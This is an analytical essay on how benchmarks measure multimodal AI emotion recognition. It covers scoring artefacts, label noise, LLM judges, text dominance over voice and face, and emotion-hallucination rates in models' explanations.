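| MME-Emotion | 6,500 video clips | The original datasets | Choose one or more labels from a list and give reasons; GPT-4o grades both | Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.3 for recognition |
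| MultiEmo-Bench | 10,344 still images | 20 viewers per image | Rate eight emotions from 0 to 100; match the most popular one and the spread of votes | GPT-5 51.1 for the most popular emotion |
| E³mo-Bench | 2,524 videos | 15 volunteers each for 383 videos; for the rest, models' drafts that people checked, and people's comparisons | Answer questions, name emotions freely, rate them on scales | GPT-5.4 for naming: 61.5 evoked, 53.3 expressed |
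| EmoPrefer | Video clips with two descriptions each | Three master's students | Choose the better description (F1) | Qwen2.5-Omni 67.2; guessing earns 50 |

None of these figures is the share of people whose feelings a model got right. Gemini 3.0 Pro's 70.5 on EmoBench-M, for instance, is the average of its scores on three levels: 69.3 for basic recognition, 62.3 for conversation and 80.0 for "socially complex" emotion, meaning humour, sarcasm and laughter. The level that sounds hardest has the highest score partly because two of its three tasks offer only two possible answers. Its third task, explaining why people laughed, has only 80 of the 5,646 items but counts for a ninth of the final score.

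Hu and colleagues call all this "emotional intelligence", a term that covers very different abilities. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six language models averaged 81 per cent on five standard tests, compared with 56 per cent for people. Those tests largely measure knowledge about emotions, such as which feeling fits a situation described in words, so a model could do well on them and still misread a face.

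If the benchmarks measured the same ability, they should rank models in much the same order. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats this kind of agreement between related tests as part of construct validity. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model that handles sound, video and text, came top in EmoPrefer, where GPT-4o scored only 59.3. In MME-Emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 17.4 for recognition, the second lowest of 20 models and well below GPT-4o's 27.8. Choosing between descriptions and choosing a label evidently require different skills, or the scoring rewards something else.

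Small differences between models' scores may be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a task with 500 items, a score near 70 per cent has a sampling margin of error of about four points either way. Gemini's four-point lead over GPT-5.2 across all 13 EmoBench-M tasks is probably not due to chance, but a lead of that size on one task could be.

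On MultiEmo-Bench, GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5.1 on five of eight measures of how well a model reproduces the spread of viewers' votes, and Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't necessarily better. On one of the five, the ordinary correlation, GPT-4o led by only 0.634 to 0.629, while two random halves of the human viewers correlated at 0.700. GPT-5.1 was better at naming the most popular emotion, by 48.1 per cent to 45.9. Chen and colleagues noticed that it tended to give low scores to every emotion except the one it rated strongest, which would help it name the most popular emotion but make it worse at reproducing the spread of votes.

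Companies have since released stronger models than any in the table, and the comparison site AIMultiple has tested some of them on single images. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 64 per cent, Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.8 Max 63, and GPT-5.6 Luna 53. Even the ten-point gap between Fable 5 and Luna was no longer reliable once the site corrected for the number of comparisons. For one picture labelled as fear, 47 of the 60 answers were "sadness", and AIMultiple suspects the label as much as the models. A commercial site's test of single images is weak evidence about video, but the results don't suggest that newer models have solved the problem.

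### One model, 86 and 28 per cent

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* (2025) tested three models on NimStim, a set of 672 photographs in which 43 actors pose expressions under eight labels, including calm and neutral. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Experimental matched human judges overall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. EMHIC Global's summary, *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, gives their scores as 86, 84 and 74 per cent respectively. The models did worst on fear, which they called surprise in 36 to 52 per cent of cases.

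The result is now dated, and high scores on such faces were not new even then. *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* reports that FaceReader, a specialised commercial program, beat human raters on standardised faces. MME-Emotion, on which GPT-4o scored 27.8, differs from NimStim in almost every respect that can affect a score.

One is the number of possible answers. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses evenly among *n* labels on the rest, then

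score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*

On EmoBench-M, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 85.6 per cent at detecting sarcasm, with two possible answers, and 72.1 per cent at naming the emotion in actors' speech, with eight. Correcting for guessing gives 71 per cent for sarcasm and 68 for speech, so most of the 13-point gap comes from the different odds of guessing correctly. Another EmoBench-M task gives credit only if a model gets both the emotion (out of seven) and the speaker's intention (out of eight) right. Random guessing would succeed about once in 56 tries, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 14.6 per cent.

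Longer lists also require finer distinctions. A model might always recognise joy, surprise and neutral faces and identify unpleasant ones, but only be able to guess whether an unpleasant face shows anger, disgust, fear or sadness. On a test with equal numbers of all seven, it would score 3/7 plus a quarter of 4/7, or 57 per cent. If it only had to identify whether each face was unpleasant, the same model would score 100 per cent.

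When a model recognises some emotions better than others, its overall score depends on the mix of emotions in the test. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* compared models with people on gestures. The best model, Pro 2, recognised 85 per cent of positive gestures and 59 per cent of negative ones, while people recognised 76 and 77 per cent. With equal numbers of each, people would score about 76 per cent and the model 72. If four-fifths of the gestures were positive, the model would score about 80 per cent and people 76. On a badly unbalanced test, a model can score well without using the picture. In TwitterLDL, an older set of images, contentment is the most popular reaction to 75 per cent of them, so a program that always answered "contentment" would score 75 per cent.

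Some MME-Emotion clips have several correct labels. For these, Zhang and colleagues divide the number of correct labels the model gives by the total number of correct labels. A model that gives one right answer for a clip with three labels gets a third of the credit, which lowers scores. But the formula doesn't penalize wrong labels, so a model that gave every possible label would get full marks.

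People recognise posed expressions much better than spontaneous ones, and NimStim's actors were trying to be understood, but this only partly explains the difference in scores. Within MME-Emotion, models scored lower on clips recorded in laboratories than on clips from "the wild". Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models mostly on wild clips. The label "wild" is also misleading, because these clips often come from films, where actors are posing too. Finally, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the clips as images without sound. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where Gemini misread a character whose fear was clear from the sound.

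### Actors and familiar scenes

Much of the material in the other video benchmarks is acted as well. EmoBench-M draws on MELD, which contains scenes from *Friends*, and RAVDESS, in which actors speak and sing set phrases. The expressed-emotion half of E³mo-Bench comes from MELD, DFEW (film clips), CAER (television clips) and MAFW (a mix of film, television and online video).

A score on such clips can support a claim about how well a model identifies what a character is meant to convey. It is a poor guide to how well the model would read emotions in a call centre, because writers, actors and directors try to make a character's emotion clear, while a worker on a difficult call may be trying to hide hers. The story also helps viewers identify the emotion, as it did for the people who rated Le Mau's actors. Models that follow a plot well can presumably benefit in the same way, but a routine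 call about a billing error has very little plot.

A model trained on web data may have seen MELD's test clips, their labels or both, because researchers published the dataset in 2018 and fans have filled the web with transcripts and discussions of *Friends*. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues took every clip from the test portions of public datasets. This works if a developer trained only on the official training portions, but not if the web data included the test files. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists such contamination, along with gaming and annotators' mistakes, among the reasons benchmark scores can be inaccurate measures of a model's ability. Comparing a model's scores on old scenes with its scores on scenes filmed after its training ended would show how much familiarity contributes.

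Training data that resembles a benchmark can raise a model's score even if no test items leaked into it. AffectGPT, a model built specifically for emotion tasks, did well on three EmoBench-M tasks, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between those tasks and its training data. On humour it scored 18.5 per cent, while random guessing would score about 50, so many of its answers were probably not in the format the scoring required.

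### Noisy labels and the cost of cleaning them

Models sometimes lose marks for answers that people prefer to the official ones. Chen and colleagues cite a user study in which participants chose GPT-4o's "wrong" answers over the dataset's labels more often than not. They attribute this to the labeling method used for older image datasets, in which annotators saw an image with one candidate emotion and said whether they felt it. An image that frightened most people could enter the dataset as an angry one if the candidate was "anger" and annotators agreed that it also made them angry.

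For MultiEmo-Bench, 20 people per image chose freely from eight emotions. Their most popular choice matched the original label for 48.5 per cent of images. That figure overstates the errors in the original datasets, because Chen and colleagues drew about half of the images from those where at least one of three models disagreed with the label. The new labels still seem better. When 50 other people judged each of 120 disputed images, 57 per cent of answers favoured the new label and 30 per cent the original one.

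Changing the labels changed how the models ranked. With the old labels, the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 43.1 per cent and GPT-5.1 scored 41.1 per cent. With one new label per image, GPT-5.1 scored 45.2 per cent and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 42.0 per cent. A company using the older benchmark to choose between the two would have picked the model that agreed less often with viewers.

Hu and colleagues cleaned EmoBench-M by another method. Three graduate students labelled each clip again, and the benchmark kept only the clips where their majority vote matched the original label. This removes mistakes, but also clips that people disagree about. Hu and colleagues conclude that models remain well below human level in many tasks, but the filtering complicates that comparison, because the reviewers' majority vote would automatically score 100 per cent on the remaining clips.

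EmoPrefer has the same problem to a greater degree. Lian and colleagues compare the best model's score of 67.2 with the 69.3 per cent agreement between pairs of annotators, which they call an upper bound. But the agreement figure comes from a harder set of clips than the model was tested on, because they kept only the clips on which all three annotators agreed. Agreement on those clips is 100 per cent by definition, so the model is about 33 points below the upper bound for its own test set, rather than two.

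### Models as judges

Human grading is slow and expensive. Ranking 20 models by comparing their descriptions of 1,000 clips in pairs would take 190,000 comparisons, so benchmark makers increasingly use language models as judges. There is good evidence for this approach in written conversations. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reports that three language models judged empathy in them almost as well as experts and much better than untrained people. The study treated empathy as a quality of communication, so the models could judge it from the text alone, whereas judging emotion in video requires knowing what was in the video.

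Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4o the video frames, the correct label, and an audio model's notes on the sound, and have it mark each step of another model's reasoning as right or wrong. On 373 steps, GPT-4o's marks agreed closely with those of five experts, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

The instructions behind those marks are flawed. The audio model is given the correct emotion and asked which features of the sound reflect it. If the label is "angry" but the voice is calm, this pushes the audio model to describe anger, and GPT-4o may then mark down a rival that correctly described the voice as calm. GPT-4o also has to accept any step that doesn't clearly contradict the evidence, so vague remarks pass. Experts who follow the same rules will agree with GPT-4o, so their agreement doesn't test the rules.

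Acting as judge, GPT-4o gave itself the highest reasoning score, 79.8, although its recognition score was below the average of the 20 models. It may reason well and still choose the wrong label. It may also give higher scores to explanations that resemble its own, and only a different judge could separate the two effects. The combined score, which averages recognition and reasoning, also puts models that give no reasons at a disadvantage. HumanOmni recognised emotions better than GPT-4o did (36.0 against 27.8), but because it answers without giving reasons, its combined score was 18.1 against GPT-4o's 53.8.

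Other checks on automated judges have gone less well. In EmoBench-M, the marks a language model gave to explanations of laughter correlated only 0.40 with people's marks, although older automatic measures did worse. In EmoPrefer, when Lian and colleagues swapped the order of the two descriptions, the best model changed its preference for about one pair in five, and GPT-4o for about one in three. Chen and colleagues had models read one another's answers before giving a final one. GPT-5's score fell from 51.1 to 47.0 per cent, apparently because it abandoned correct answers after reading those of weaker models, while the score of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, rose from 35.1 to 38.3.

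Models can also influence a test by helping to write it. For most videos in E³mo-Bench, two models described the pictures and the sound, GPT-5.4 combined the descriptions into a list of emotions, and people checked the list. A checker who sees "wistful" on a list may well accept it without having thought of the word themselves. GPT-5.4 then took the test and came first at naming emotions, by four points for evoked emotion and one for expressed emotion. It came second or third on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Its lead in naming could reflect real skill, but having helped write the answers would produce the same pattern.

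Gao and colleagues soften the scoring by giving credit for near misses. They place each emotion word in a space with three scales (valence, activation and dominance, the feeling of being in control) and calculate the similarity of two words from the distance *d* between them:

similarity = exp( −*d*² / 2σ² )^γ

Here σ and γ set how quickly credit falls with distance. Mistaking surprise for joy therefore loses less credit than mistaking anger for joy, which is sensible if a system only has to respond in roughly the right tone. GPT-5.4's score of 61.5 is an average degree of closeness, not a percentage of correct answers.

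### The benchmark makers' case

The makers answer much of this well by arguing that perceived emotion is worth predicting for its own sake. People respond to how others seem because they have little other evidence. An archivist searching for tense scenes wants the ones that viewers find tense, and software that describes a film to blind people should report what sighted viewers would notice. For these purposes, observers' votes are the correct answer, even though they are a poor guide to self-reports. In Kane's terms, this more modest claim needs fewer inferences, so there are fewer that could be wrong.

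This reply also justifies some of the cleaning. If observers can't agree about a clip, a test of perceived emotion has no single correct answer to grade against, and Hu and colleagues say they put reliable labels ahead of ambiguity. Keeping the whole spread of votes, as Chen and colleagues did, also measures perceived emotion, without discarding the items observers disagreed about.

This works only when benchmark makers say what they are measuring, and some do so more carefully than others. Chen and colleagues told annotators to report their own feelings, not those of the person in the picture. Gao and colleagues define expressed emotion as what people convey through face and body, but they sort videos partly by whether software detects a face, which leaves out the many scenes that move viewers because of somebody's face. Zhang and colleagues describe recognising "emotional states" and finding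 what triggered them, although labels taken from existing datasets can't establish either. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, is also imprecise, putting emotions evoked in viewers and emotions attributed to the people shown into one family of tasks.

Stating what a model predicts fixes the problem with the labels but not the others. The observers still come from particular places, and the clips largely from drama. A hospital that wanted to know how its nurses sound to patients could reasonably use a model that predicts listeners' impressions, if patients had supplied the labels and the test recordings were real calls. A score on clips from *Friends* wouldn't justify that use, and even a score from the right test wouldn't show which nurses care about their patients.

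## Which signals produce the answer

A benchmark score shows how often a model's answers matched the labels, but not which part of the recording produced those answers. When a multimodal model processes the call-centre worker's video call, it receives her face, her voice and the words "I'm fine", often with a transcript as well. If it answers "content", its seller may say that it read her face, although it might have given the same answer with the camera off. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that the words in recorded speech predicted emotion about as well as the sound of the voice, and sometimes better. Pictures can also contribute little, since replacing them with random images barely lowered CLIP's score on the posts in Mult²EMo.

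### Removing, swapping and opposing inputs

The simplest test is to remove an input and score the model again. A fall in accuracy shows that the model was using the input. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because two inputs can carry the same information. Suppose, with invented figures, that guessing gives the correct answer for 20 per cent of clips, and that a model is correct for 40 per cent with the face alone, 60 per cent with the words alone and 62 per cent with both. Removing the face from the full recording lowers accuracy by only 2 points, although the model scores 20 points above guessing with the face alone.

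Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoMM*, deal with this by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It averages what an input adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive. In the example,

value of the face = ½ × (40 − 20) + ½ × (62 − 60) = 11

value of the words = ½ × (60 − 20) + ½ × (62 − 40) = 31

The two values add up to 42, the model's whole gain over guessing, and the words account for about three-quarters of it.

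Removal tests can mislead in other ways. Taking away the transcript doesn't take away the words, because a model can recognise them in the sound. Researchers also often run the text-only version on a different model, so they can't separate the effect of the sound from the difference between models. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* compared two OpenAI models of nearly equal accuracy on the same eNTERFACE'05 transcripts, without the sound. One model still made fewer errors when a line's words didn't match the speaker's voice, while the mismatch had no clear effect on the other.

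A model can also use an input without its overall accuracy changing much. In the same study, adding sound changed more than a third of the answers from GLM-4-Voice, a Chinese speech model, but with one prompt its accuracy barely moved, from 72.9 to 72.0 per cent. Anyone who compared only those two figures would wrongly conclude that the model ignored the sound.

A model may handle an incomplete recording badly, so researchers can replace an input with one from another clip instead of removing it. To find out which input determines the model's answer when they conflict, researchers build or select clips whose face, voice and words suggest different emotions.

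| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an input | The score depends on that input | Whether the model uses an input that repeats what another one contains |
| Swap it for a random one | The content of the input affects the answers | Whether a better model could get more out of the input |
| Make the inputs disagree | Which input the model follows in a conflict | Which input is right about the person, or which one the model uses when they agree |

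### Neutral words, emotional voices

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested models on sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", which actors had spoken with various emotions. With the sound alone, the five models that accept audio scored between 16.5 and 34.9 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Adding the transcript, which contained no new information, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 34.9 to 41.7 per cent but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0 to 19.8. Models answered "neutral" far too often, apparently because the words were neutral.

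The models did no better on laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, scoring between 15.7 and 22.7 per cent, while a program that always gave the most common answer would have scored 32.6. On sarcastic lines from television, where the words and the voice disagree, only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat that kind of program, scoring 42.6 per cent against 39.0. Models mostly labelled these lines "ridicule" or "frustration", so they evidently detected that something was off but not what the speaker felt. Their sarcasm scores were usually higher with sound than with the transcript alone, but this doesn't show that they used the voice, because the two scores use different answer keys (the emotion in the words for the transcript, the implied emotion for the sound).

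Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, tested mismatches in both directions. Their benchmark, TWIN-SER, has 378 synthetic clips. In one, somebody announces in a panicked voice that the emergency exit is blocked. In another, somebody mentions casually that the building is on fire. A language model wrote the scenarios and decided the correct emotion for each, and twelve people discarded clips in which the voice didn't clearly convey it. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 75.4 per cent on RAVDESS, whose actors speak neutral sentences, and 34.7 per cent on TWIN-SER. The RAVDESS score shows that the model can use a voice when the words don't compete with it. (The same model's 34.0 per cent on neutral sentences in LISTEN, some of them from RAVDESS, suggests that the choice of clips and the form of the question matter a great deal too.)

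Peng and colleagues report similar drops for older speech models, but conflict may not be the cause. HuBERT fell from 80.1 per cent on a dataset it had trained on to 32.9 on TWIN-SER. It also scored only 34.4 per cent on Emo-Emilia, a dataset that was new to it but had no deliberate conflicts, so unfamiliar recordings could explain most of its fall. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 70.6 per cent on Emo-Emilia, which makes conflict, or the synthetic voices, a more likely explanation for its result on TWIN-SER. The researchers' remedy, DAS, analyses words and sound separately before combining them. It reached 59.4 per cent on TWIN-SER, 12 points above the best existing model, but only 51.1 per cent on Emo-Emilia, so a developer who adopted it would gain accuracy on sarcasm but lose it on ordinary speech.

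Engineered conflicts between words and voice probably exaggerate how much everyday ones increase errors. The incongruence study measured how far words and voice differed in valence, activation and dominance in existing recordings. For OpenAI's audio model, an increase of one standard deviation in this gap raised the odds of an error by 15 to 25 per cent. On lines from *Friends*, that would mean about 45 errors in every 100 lines instead of 42. The effect was statistically clear only for that model on *Friends* and on CMU-MOSEI's online videos, although Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio also made more errors on eNTERFACE'05 when the gap was larger. On *Friends*, the effect disappeared when the researchers measured the voices with different software.

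In 23.9 per cent of the mismatched lines from *Friends*, the voice indicated the correct emotion and the transcript a wrong one, compared with about 3 per cent in eNTERFACE'05. Yet the model was slightly less accurate on *Friends* with sound than without it (58.0 per cent against 59.7 per cent, both using the simpler prompt).

### Why the words win

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ACR-Net*, blame training recordings in which tone and words agree. A model can do well on such recordings from the words alone, so nothing pushes it to learn the tone. An experiment in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) supports the idea that training matters. Adding recordings of spoken words to an audio model's training raised its score at spotting keywords by 76 points and cut its score at recognising emotion by 14 points. Further training on a much smaller set of acted emotional speech then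 raised the emotion score from 0.21 to as much as 0.54, above its original 0.35, and lowered the keyword score by about five points.

A model may also register a signal without using it. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, gave six audio models recordings with contradictory text, such as a woman's voice with a transcript that described the speaker as male. On average, the models followed the text 78 per cent of the time. In Qwen2-Audio, the model with the strongest bias, a simple classifier could recover the speaker's gender perfectly from the internal signals, so the model had this information but followed the text. When the researchers stopped the model's middle layers from drawing on the false claim, the share of free-form answers that followed the text fell from 100 to 38 per cent. In multiple-choice questions, cutting the direct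 link between the claim and the answer changed nothing.

The result covers one model, and gender is much easier than emotion to detect in a voice. But it shows that a low score on a conflict test can have two causes that need different fixes. A model that doesn't detect the tone needs different training, while one that detects it but bases its answer on the words may need only a change in how it combines the two.

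### When face and voice disagree

*Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CA-MER, a benchmark of 1,500 film and television clips. In 500 clips only the face matches what the researchers call the true emotion, in 500 only the voice does, and in 500 both do. Models describe the emotion in their own words, and accuracy is the share of the emotions they name that match the reference.

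| Model | Inputs | Only the face matches | Only the voice matches | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Sound, text | 29.4% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Chat-UniVi | Video, text | 43.4% | 42.3% | 50.4% |
| VITA-1.5 | Video, sound, text | 49.4% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| Emotion-LLaMA | Video, sound, text | 47.7% | 59.9% | 59.2% |
| MoSEAR (the proposed remedy) | Video, sound, text | 58.4% | 65.3% | 67.7% |

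Emotion-LLaMA, a model built for emotion tasks, scored 12 points lower when the correct answer came from the face than when it came from the voice. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to how the model splits its input into small units called tokens. It receives 256 tokens of video and only one of sound, and it gives the sound token far more attention than any one video token. When they trained versions with more copies of the sound token, the bias towards sound shrank, and at 256 copies it reversed.

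Their remedy, MoSEAR, adds small trainable modules for visual and non-visual input, with a gate that keeps the weight on each between 0.4 and 0.6. As the model answers, MoSEAR also shifts attention from sound to video in the parts of the network that focus most on sound. The gap fell from 12 points to 7, and accuracy rose in all three sets. An earlier method that amplified visual attention everywhere had improved results when the face showed the correct emotion but worsened them when the voice did.

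The labelling method limits what we can conclude from these numbers. GPT-4o labelled the sound and the video separately, a version of Emotion-LLaMA labelled the whole clip, and the emotion that two of the three labels shared was treated as the "true" one. Three people checked the labels, but Emotion-LLaMA's label had decided the "true" emotion in every conflict clip. The sound labels also don't isolate tone. GPT-4o's notes on one clip cite the speaker's choice of words as evidence of anger, so some of the reliance on "audio" may be reliance on words.

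EmoMM, by Sun and colleagues, is a set of 4,000 Chinese and English clips. Five people labelled the transcript, sound and silent video of each English clip separately, on a scale from negative to positive. The Chinese clips already had separate labels. When the inputs agreed, video supplied 33.3 per cent of the total Shapley value, a measure of how much each input contributes to a model's answer. When they conflicted, video's share fell to 20.8 per cent. Models were most likely to follow text, then sound, then video. Masking everything except the person turned video's contribution from negative to positive, so irrelevant background was part of the problem.

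Stronger models still lose accuracy when a clip's inputs conflict, but perhaps less than weaker ones do. Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.9 per cent when the inputs agreed and 56.2 when they conflicted, while Qwen2.5-Omni scored 52.1 and 46.5. A method that detects conflicts and redirects attention raised Qwen's score on conflicting clips to 51.3, but it needs access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

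### Reasons that leave out half the evidence

Some emotion models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit many of the cues in a clip, so removal tests are still useful. In *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), several of CA-MER's makers checked such reasoning on 300 clips for which people had listed the visible and audible cues. Three of the four existing models they tested mentioned only 49 to 55 per cent of the cues. The fourth had trained on the dataset that the clips came from. In one case, AffectGPT-R1 based its answer on a crying tone and overlooked the furrowed brow and sad eyes.

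The researchers then hid either the video or the sound and asked about the hidden input, for example whether a hidden video showed a frown. The existing models correctly said no to between 35 and 57 per cent of questions about hidden video, and to between 26 and 38 per cent of those about hidden sound. Otherwise they invented the cue, usually one that fitted the input they still had. So when a model's explanation mentions someone's face, that is weak evidence that the model used the face. One weakness of the test is that a model that always said no would score 100 per cent.

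Their training method, OPPO, rewards a model for mentioning the cues that people listed. It also compares the model's behaviour with and without most of one input, using the term

Σ D_KL( *p* ‖ *p*_masked )

Here *p* is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible next word when it has the full recording, and *p*_masked is the same set when 70 per cent of one input is hidden. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. Training increases the divergence for words that describe the hidden input. If the model is as likely to write "she frowns" without the video as with it, the claim did not come from the video.

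OPPO raised the share of cues mentioned from 58 to 70 per cent, compared with the same model trained without these additions. Correct answers about hidden video rose from 59 to 76 per cent, and those about hidden sound from 33 to 51 per cent. The emotion labels improved much less, from an average of 77.9 to 81.1 across nine datasets. The model could evidently name the expected emotion in most cases without describing the evidence properly, so a correct label does not guarantee that the accompanying explanation is sound.

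### Agreement, conflict and feeling

All these remedies aim to make models weigh their inputs better, but even a model that weighed them perfectly could misjudge what a person feels when the inputs agree. A worker whose employer expects cheerfulness can keep her face, voice and words cheerful for a whole shift, whatever she feels. CA-MER, however, treats a clip as showing the true emotion if all its labels agree.

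Suppose, again with invented figures, that she is happy in 20 of 100 calls, and that her face, voice and words are all cheerful in 90 per cent of her happy calls and 75 per cent of the others. All three would then be cheerful in 78 calls, and she would be happy in 18 of those, or 23 per cent. The three matching signals raise the estimate by only 3 points. Agreement is strong evidence of a feeling only if the signals would usually disagree without it, and customer-service training aims to make them agree whatever the worker feels.

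Conflict between signals is just as easy to over-interpret. In one CA-MER clip, a woman smiles while speaking sarcastically. The reference explanation, which GPT-4o wrote to fit the label "angry", attributes the mismatch to a deliberate attempt to hide annoyance. The clip doesn't establish that, since she might be both amused and annoyed, or she might smile whenever she is sarcastic.

*Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026), a proposal for research on hidden emotion, argues that a mismatch between signals may come from mixed emotions, a personal style of expression or the context, and that concealment may produce no obvious mismatch. Nicolle Pillion's hoarse voice could clash with her kind words on every call even if she hid nothing. A system that treated mismatches as concealment would flag people like her and miss the workers who hide their feelings best.

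Wang and Zhou propose a dataset with separate labels for the emotion a person expresses, the emotion they feel and whether they are concealing it. The last two labels would need support from the person's own report, the design of the experiment or other independent evidence. They would use clips with edited faces or voices only to test how models handle conflicting signals, because editing a face doesn't show that anyone masked a feeling. This standard is sound, but parts of the plan don't meet it. They also suggest using film clips, where annotators could label only what a character seems to hide. Their training method assumes that the input that disagrees with the others is noise, but when someone conceals a feeling, that input might be the only one that reveals it.

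### When relying on the words is right

A model's reliance on text could be justified if a person's words and circumstances are the best available evidence of what they feel. In EmoMM, the labels for whole clips agreed most closely with the labels people gave to the transcripts alone. That conflicts with a popular figure, repeated by Wang and Zhou, that faces convey 55 per cent of emotion in daily interaction, voices 38 and words 7. In the incongruence study, giving OpenAI's audio model the preceding lines of a *Friends* scene raised its accuracy by three to four points. People who judged Le Mau's actors also relied more on the story than on the face.

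This defence is weakest for the people whom a voice or face system is supposed to catch. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a caller to a crisis line who says that everything is fine in a voice that suggests otherwise. If 1,000 callers say they are fine and 50 of them are not, a model that labelled them all as fine from the transcript would be 95 per cent accurate but would miss all 50 who needed help. Using the voice might find some of them, but listeners to the monologues in MuSE misjudged how activated speakers felt, so there is little reason to expect that it would find most.

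For ordinary calls, relying on the words can be the right choice, but it is wrong to sell the result as a reading of the face. Buyers who believe that description pay for cameras that add little, and workers put up with being filmed for little benefit. Anyone checking the system for bias would examine how it treats different faces, though its errors may come from dialect or from speaking a second language. A worker who discovered that the transcript decides her score could raise it by telling every customer she is delighted to help. "Her words sound content" would describe such a model's output accurately, and a manager could see from it that the score adds little to reading the transcript.

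## When models claim more than the evidence allows

A model overclaims if it answers "she is content" after using only the transcript, because that statement about the worker's emotion is stronger than the evidence for it. The statement may still be true, and a weaker answer such as "she sounds content" can be wrong without being an overclaim.

This section separates four kinds of overclaim because each needs its own test and remedy. The table shows how they might look if a user uploaded the call in which the worker smiles and says "I'm fine".

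| Kind of overclaim | Example answer | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cue | "Her trembling voice shows that she is nervous." (The uploaded clip has no sound.) | "The clip has no sound. She smiles throughout." |
| Unmarked inference from expression to feeling | "She is happy." | "She looks happy." |
| Excess confidence | "I'm 95 per cent sure that viewers would call her happy." (The model is right about 60 per cent of such clips.) | "Viewers would probably call her happy, but I'm wrong about four clips in ten like this one." |
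| Answer to a question the evidence can't settle | "She is hiding how much she hates her job." | "The clip can't show that. You would have to ask her." |

A tester can find an invented cue by comparing the answer with the recording, and an unmarked inference by reading the answer closely. Detecting excess confidence requires checking many answers. To test whether a model will admit that it can't tell, the tester has to ask questions that the recording doesn't settle.

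### Checking explanations claim by claim

Han and colleagues found invented cues by hiding the video or the sound and asking yes-or-no questions about it. Most users ask open questions, though, and get a paragraph back. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, introduced a score for such paragraphs, the Emotion Hallucination Rate. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for output that a model's input doesn't support.)

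A language model first splits the answer into separate claims and sorts them into six facets. Three concern what the recording contains: expression (the face), action (movement and gesture) and audio (the sound of the voice). The others concern reasoning: instinct (an immediate impression), logic (a step from the evidence) and conclusion (the final judgement). An answer about the worker might include one claim of each type: her lips curve upwards, she nods, her voice is warm, she comes across as friendly, the smile and the tone point the same way, and she is happy. Other models then judge whether the evidence supports each claim, and

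rate = unsupported claims / all claims

If the worker never nodded, one claim in six is unsupported, a rate of 17 per cent. Zeng and colleagues used this method to test 19 models on 532 clips. The table gives the rate for eight of the models.

| Model | Claims about the recording | Claims about reasoning | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 6.1 | 18.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 14.0 | 16.9 | 16.1 |
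| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.4 | 20.1 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o (ten frames, no sound) | 19.2 | 25.9 | 24.4 |
| AffectGPT | 48.7 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
| HumanOmni | 39.8 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 51.6 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
| R1-Omni | 42.2 | 40.6 | 41.3 |

The last four models, all built for emotion tasks or for understanding people, made the most unsupported claims about what they had seen and heard. Three of them are about as large as Qwen2.5-Omni, so size doesn't explain this. Zeng and colleagues suspect that emotion training makes a model favour wording that typically goes with an emotion and weakens the link between its reasoning and its conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, Qwen2.5-Omni still reached an unsupported conclusion in 13 per cent of cases, AffectGPT in 21 per cent and R1-Omni in 53 per cent.

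An error rate per claim can make answers look safer than they are. If 15 per cent of claims are unsupported and errors fall at random, an answer with ten claims has an 80 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The true figure is probably lower, because Zeng and colleagues found that errors cluster and that a mistake about a cue tends to lead to mistakes in the reasoning that follows. Padding answers with safe observations could also lower a model's rate.

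The judges are another weakness. They are Qwen models, and so are the five models with the lowest rates. On 100 sampled answers, the automatic scores tracked those of three human experts closely, with a correlation of 0.84, but agreement of that kind could coexist with a small tilt towards the judges' own relatives. (Family resemblance doesn't guarantee a good score, since the older Qwen2-Audio reached only 29.5 per cent.)

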